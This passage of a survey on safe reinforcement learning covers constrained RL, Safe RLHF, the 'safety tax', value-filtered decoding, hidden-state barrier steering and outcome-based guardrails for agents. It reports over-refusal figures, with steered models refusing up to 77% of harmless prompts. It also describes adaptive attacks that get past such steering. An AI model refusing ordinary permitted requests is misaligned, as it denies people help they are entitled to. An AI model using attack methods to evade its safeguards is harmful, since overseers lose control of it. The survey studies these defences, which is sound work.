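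The paper proves that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every update in such a conflict raises the return and lowers the risk. It also proves that the controller reaches nearly minimal risk after a finite number of updates. But learned critics give only approximate gradients, and the process can stop at any point where no small change helps, even if that point is not the constrained optimum.

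### A target for the return

Epigraph methods, which So and Fan have combined with deep reinforcement learning, turn the constrained problem into a question about a target. For a target return $z$, they look for a controller that stays safe and also earns at least $z$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min\Big\{ \min_t g(s_t),\ \ G(\pi) - z \Big\} \ \ge\ 0$$

The highest target for which this is possible is the constrained optimum. The target becomes part of the state, like the remaining budget earlier. After a reward $r$, the remaining target is $(z-r)/\gamma$. There is no Lagrange multiplier to oscillate, but the value function has an extra input, and the agent has to search for the highest achievable target from each starting state. Rao and colleagues note that the formulation is for deterministic problems. With random dynamics, a single target would have to hold along every trajectory.

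### Checking the network against a model

In all of these methods, an error in a network can cause a failure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) sets up the problem so that such errors lower the reward instead. The method requires an exact, deterministic model of the system and a small region around a resting point where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system safe. For the car, this region could be the states in which it is almost still and some distance from the wall.

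In the first phase, a network learns to bring the system into this region from as many states as possible, without a failure on the way. It learns from a "safe-arrival" value function, whose optimal controller reaches the region in the shortest possible time. Speed matters because the method only looks ahead for a fixed time. A longer look-ahead would cover more states, but it would also add constraints that the computer has to handle at every step.

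A second network then learns the actual task. Before the system carries out any action, a simulation checks that the first network could still bring the system to the safe region afterwards, and a final layer changes the proposed action to the closest one that passes. This filter is part of the controller, and training runs through it. Nobody has to verify the first network. If it brakes too weakly, the simulation detects this, and the car has to start braking earlier.

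Yun and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is safe if it starts in a state that the first network can handle. They also prove that the best such controller has the highest return of any controller that the simulation can certify. If the constrained optimum is one of these, the method can reach it exactly. Otherwise, the loss in return depends on how good the first network is. They tested the method on keeping a simple vehicle in its lane and on flying a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables in loops. It had no failures and earned a higher return than all the other methods tested.

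Ten variables are too many for a grid, but a humanoid robot has far more. The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of the modeled 5, the guarantee fails unless the designer has added a margin.

### Penalties against constrained algorithms

The 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym compared constrained policy optimization (CPO), then the best-known algorithm designed for constraints, with simpler methods that subtract a learned penalty from the reward, and found that the simpler methods performed better. Massiani and colleagues cite this as an example of how penalties often worked in practice, though theorists treated them as a crude heuristic.

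According to Liu and colleagues, most methods for safe reinforcement learning now use learned penalties of this kind. But the plain form no longer looks like a strong solution. It oscillates around the limit, and newer algorithms usually achieve lower cost and often higher return.

The ranking also depends on the limit. The 2026 tests by Rao and colleagues included a successor to CPO that first updates the controller to raise its return and then moves it back towards the permitted set. With a limit of zero and an adversary, this successor had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on 10 of the 11 tasks, but also lower returns on 10 of them. On one ant task, it learned to walk backwards.

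The theory of safe value functions supports using a fixed failure penalty above a known threshold, but none of the methods in those tests did so. The closest evidence comes from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, whose learned failure penalty reduced both collisions and returns. Directly comparing a fixed penalty above the threshold with the newer algorithms, on the same tasks and with a limit of zero, would show how much the algorithms' extra complexity helps.

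## Do these ideas apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

We can treat a language model as a controller. The state is the conversation so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the conversation with that token added. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the model to maximise the reward predicted by a second model, which they trained on people's preferences between answers.

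The engineer knows much less with a language model than with a car. Adding a token to a text is easy to simulate, but nobody has a reliable model of what a user or a website will do next. There is also no formula for the failure set, because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning. Developers therefore train a classifier on labelled examples and use its output as the safety margin.

A chatbot is easier to keep safe in one respect, because it can stop or refuse at almost any point. Nearly every unfinished answer is therefore still in the viability kernel, and the hard part is staying safe while still being useful.

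### Separate scores for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced the first widely used constrained version of RLHF. Crowdworkers compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these data to train a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

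Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost must be. A learned Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, as in other primal-dual methods.

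This is weaker than a zero budget in an ordinary CMDP, because the negative costs of harmless answers can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. With $d=0$, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 satisfy the constraint.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared answers in pairs, the final model's Elo rating (the kind of score used to rank chess players) was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Both could rise because the original model was far from the best possible on either measure, so these gains don't show how much the constraint reduces helpfulness.

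They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the learned multiplier. Low and high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the learned multiplier. If strong duality holds, the constrained optimum also maximises the penalised reward at some fixed weight. The learned multiplier would then have done better either because of how it affected training or because they didn't try a good enough fixed weight.

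The cost model's errors limit what these methods can achieve. It classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Even if an optimiser satisfied the constraint exactly, the failure set it avoided would be wrong for about one answer in seven.

Later work has mostly tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint with high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. The trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost level, so mild answers can no longer make up for a terrible one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the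 model generates text.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which recalls the failure penalties of safe value functions. But RLHF normally also penalises departures from the original model, with some weight $\beta$, and this has much the same effect as an entropy bonus. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\; e^{(R(y,x) - \lambda C(y,x))/\beta}$$

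where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. Any answer that the original model could give therefore keeps some positive probability, however large the penalty.

### The safety tax

Developers often find that safety training makes a model worse at other things. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in models that reason at length before they answer. They started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, and the other, SafeChain, contains long chains of reasoning. This fine-tuning was supervised imitation, with no reward or explicit constraint.

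| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| ...then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| ...then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The averages are somewhat noisy because one of the three benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 12 before the refusal training and 4 after. Huang and colleagues conclude that training in this order seems to make a trade-off between safety and reasoning unavoidable.

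The constraint alone can't explain the loss. The benchmarks consist of mathematics and science questions, whose correct answers are rarely harmful. A model that refused harmful questions and answered all others as s1.1-32B did would be safe and lose almost nothing on these benchmarks. Fine-tuning more likely causes the loss by changing parameters that the model uses for both kinds of question. Another model in the same study, LIMO32B, lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, its score on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

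The constraint does make the model less helpful to the person asking on requests like the serial killer question, where no safe answer is as helpful as an unsafe one. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure this loss of helpfulness.

Later work supports the view that the training method causes much of the tax. *Beyond SFT* (2025) attributes it to forgetting during supervised fine-tuning and recommends reinforcement learning instead. Huang and colleagues had already suspected that unfamiliar training text contributed. After training on SafeChain, whose text came from a related DeepSeek model, DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore rewrites safety data to resemble the model's own output.

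*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides the most informative comparison. The model learns from token-by-token feedback on text it generates itself, instead of imitating complete safe answers. Across five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, it scored 3.04 points higher than an imitation method called ThinkSafe, and its average safety score was also higher. Because both scores improved, ThinkSafe had not reached the best possible trade-off between safety and capability.

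*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) changes the updates instead of the data. It removes the part of each safety update that would, at least for small steps, worsen a measure of general ability. Hao and colleagues handled conflicting updates for controllers in a similar way.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which trains with automatically checkable rewards, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning score from the model before safety training. This is a sensible test of a training method, but the performance lost to the constraint is the difference between the best unconstrained model and the best safe one, and nobody knows how well either would perform. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also concludes from the evidence that safety and usefulness should be measured together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

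### A value for unfinished answers

Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and correct its output as it writes. The first words of a harmful answer often look harmless, so this requires a value function that estimates from a partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, adapted the reachability value. Their state $z_t$ is the vector of numbers inside the network after its latest token, known as a hidden state. The margin $\ell$ is 0.5 minus the probability that a classifier assigns to the text being offensive. The value is the worst margin ahead:

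$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\ \ell(z_\tau)$$

$V$ describes what happens if the model continues by always choosing the most likely token, with no maximum over controllers. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that failure is unavoidable, as it would for the car. If the value drops below a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest value.

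A network trained to predict $V$ for five open models flagged offensive answers 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. For Llama2-7b, it recognised 98% of unsafe answers and 75% of safe ones. However, only 14% of Llama2-7b's answers on one test set were unsafe, and at that rate about three in five alarms would be false.

Steering made between 54% and 85% of the unsafe answers safe, depending on the model. The steered answers were also less related to the prompts than those produced with two earlier methods. In one published example, the steered model avoids a violent passage by asking how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. The same classifier defined failure in training and scored the results, and it detects only offensive language.

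*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) covers models that sample their tokens. The value of a partial answer is the probability that it will end up safe if the original model finishes it. The method blocks every token that would take this probability below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. If the values are exact and some token always passes, this never lowers the probability of a safe answer.

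They also bound how often the filter interferes needlessly. Suppose the original model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, and $c$ is 0.3. Once the value has dropped below 0.3, the answer will turn out unsafe at least 70% of the time. Only 10% of all answers are unsafe, so at most $0.1/0.7 = 14.3\%$ can ever drop that low, and at most 30% of these, or 4.3% of all answers, would have ended safely. The filter therefore interferes with at most $4.3/90 = 4.8\%$ of safe answers. In general, if the original model is safe with probability $p$, the bound is

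$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This argument fails when the value is learned. Einbinder and colleagues restore the bound on needless interference by choosing the threshold with a separate set of safe answers, but this doesn't restore the guarantee on safety. In practice their algorithm also tries only a limited number of tokens, and if all of them fail the check, it uses the one with the highest value.

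On three datasets in one experiment, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, 76% to 93.5%, and 86% to 92.5%. However, the settings allowed it to interfere with up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the answers that would have been safe anyway. The same language model provided the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the results would not reveal any blind spots it has.

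### Barriers inside the network

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers of hidden states as control barrier functions. When a classifier marks the current hidden state as unsafe, a formula gives the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. The formula assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction, at least over one step.

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected state stays in the set that the classifiers mark as safe, or moves back towards it. They acknowledge that this guarantee covers the hidden states and not the text, and that it is useful only if the classifiers have learned the right boundary. An attacker can look for prompts where the learned boundary is wrong. A worst-case design for a car can rely on measured limits on the disturbances, but there are no such limits on what a user may type.

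On Gemma-2-9b, steering cut the success rate of nine standard attacks from 19.5% to zero, but an attack that adapts to the defence fell only from 70% to 53%. On the other three models, the adaptive attack succeeded between 2% and 25% of the time.

Stronger steering made the method safer and less useful. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B:

| Steering strength | Adaptive attack succeeds | Refuses harmless prompts | General knowledge | School mathematics |
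|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Tran and colleagues recommend a steering strength of 0.01 and say the models remain useful. That is fair for three of the models, whose mathematics scores changed by less than two points, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half its mathematics score even with the weakest steering.

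A barrier also allows the system to come arbitrarily close to the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that a different kind of barrier keeps the system a fixed distance from a toxicity threshold, under conditions that an engineer must certify for the model. They demonstrate this barrier on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

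### Agents that can't just refuse

An agent that drives a car or spends money can do harm without writing anything offensive, and refusing to act may not help. A car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the agent declines to steer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore define failure by outcomes. For a driving agent, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

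Pandya and colleagues used the discounted safety equation from reachability to train a small language model as a guardrail, a value-based safety filter for any agent. The value is again the smallest margin on the safest available trajectory, but the guardrail has to estimate it from text, such as a description of the road or the contents of a web page.

When this model drove by itself in simulation, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version given the car's true position succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%. GPT-5, which received no training for the task and used minimal reasoning, succeeded in 40%.

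The researchers also tested a more conventional guardrail, which predicts only whether the next action will cause a collision. Pairing it with a good recovery policy did not substantially raise the success rate, because it usually raised the alarm after the point of no return. Without a recovery policy, this guardrail had the fewest failures of all, but only because the simulation ended when it raised the alarm.

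The shopping agent can also reach a state where it can no longer succeed. It can remove at most five items before checkout, so wasting a removal on a cheap item can make it impossible to get the cart below the $50 limit. The trained guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without training for this task, so this small test doesn't show that an agent needs a learned safety value for shopping.

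In a third task, the guardrail could only give advice to a driver, played by another language model. Its advice reduced failures from 55% to 25% of runs, but only from 68% to 57% when the driver ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so the task tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the manoeuvre.

None of these results comes with a proof of safety. In the driving task, the learned monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail. Training also requires a simulator that reliably reports whether an action led to harm, and Pandya and colleagues note that many areas where agents work don't have one.
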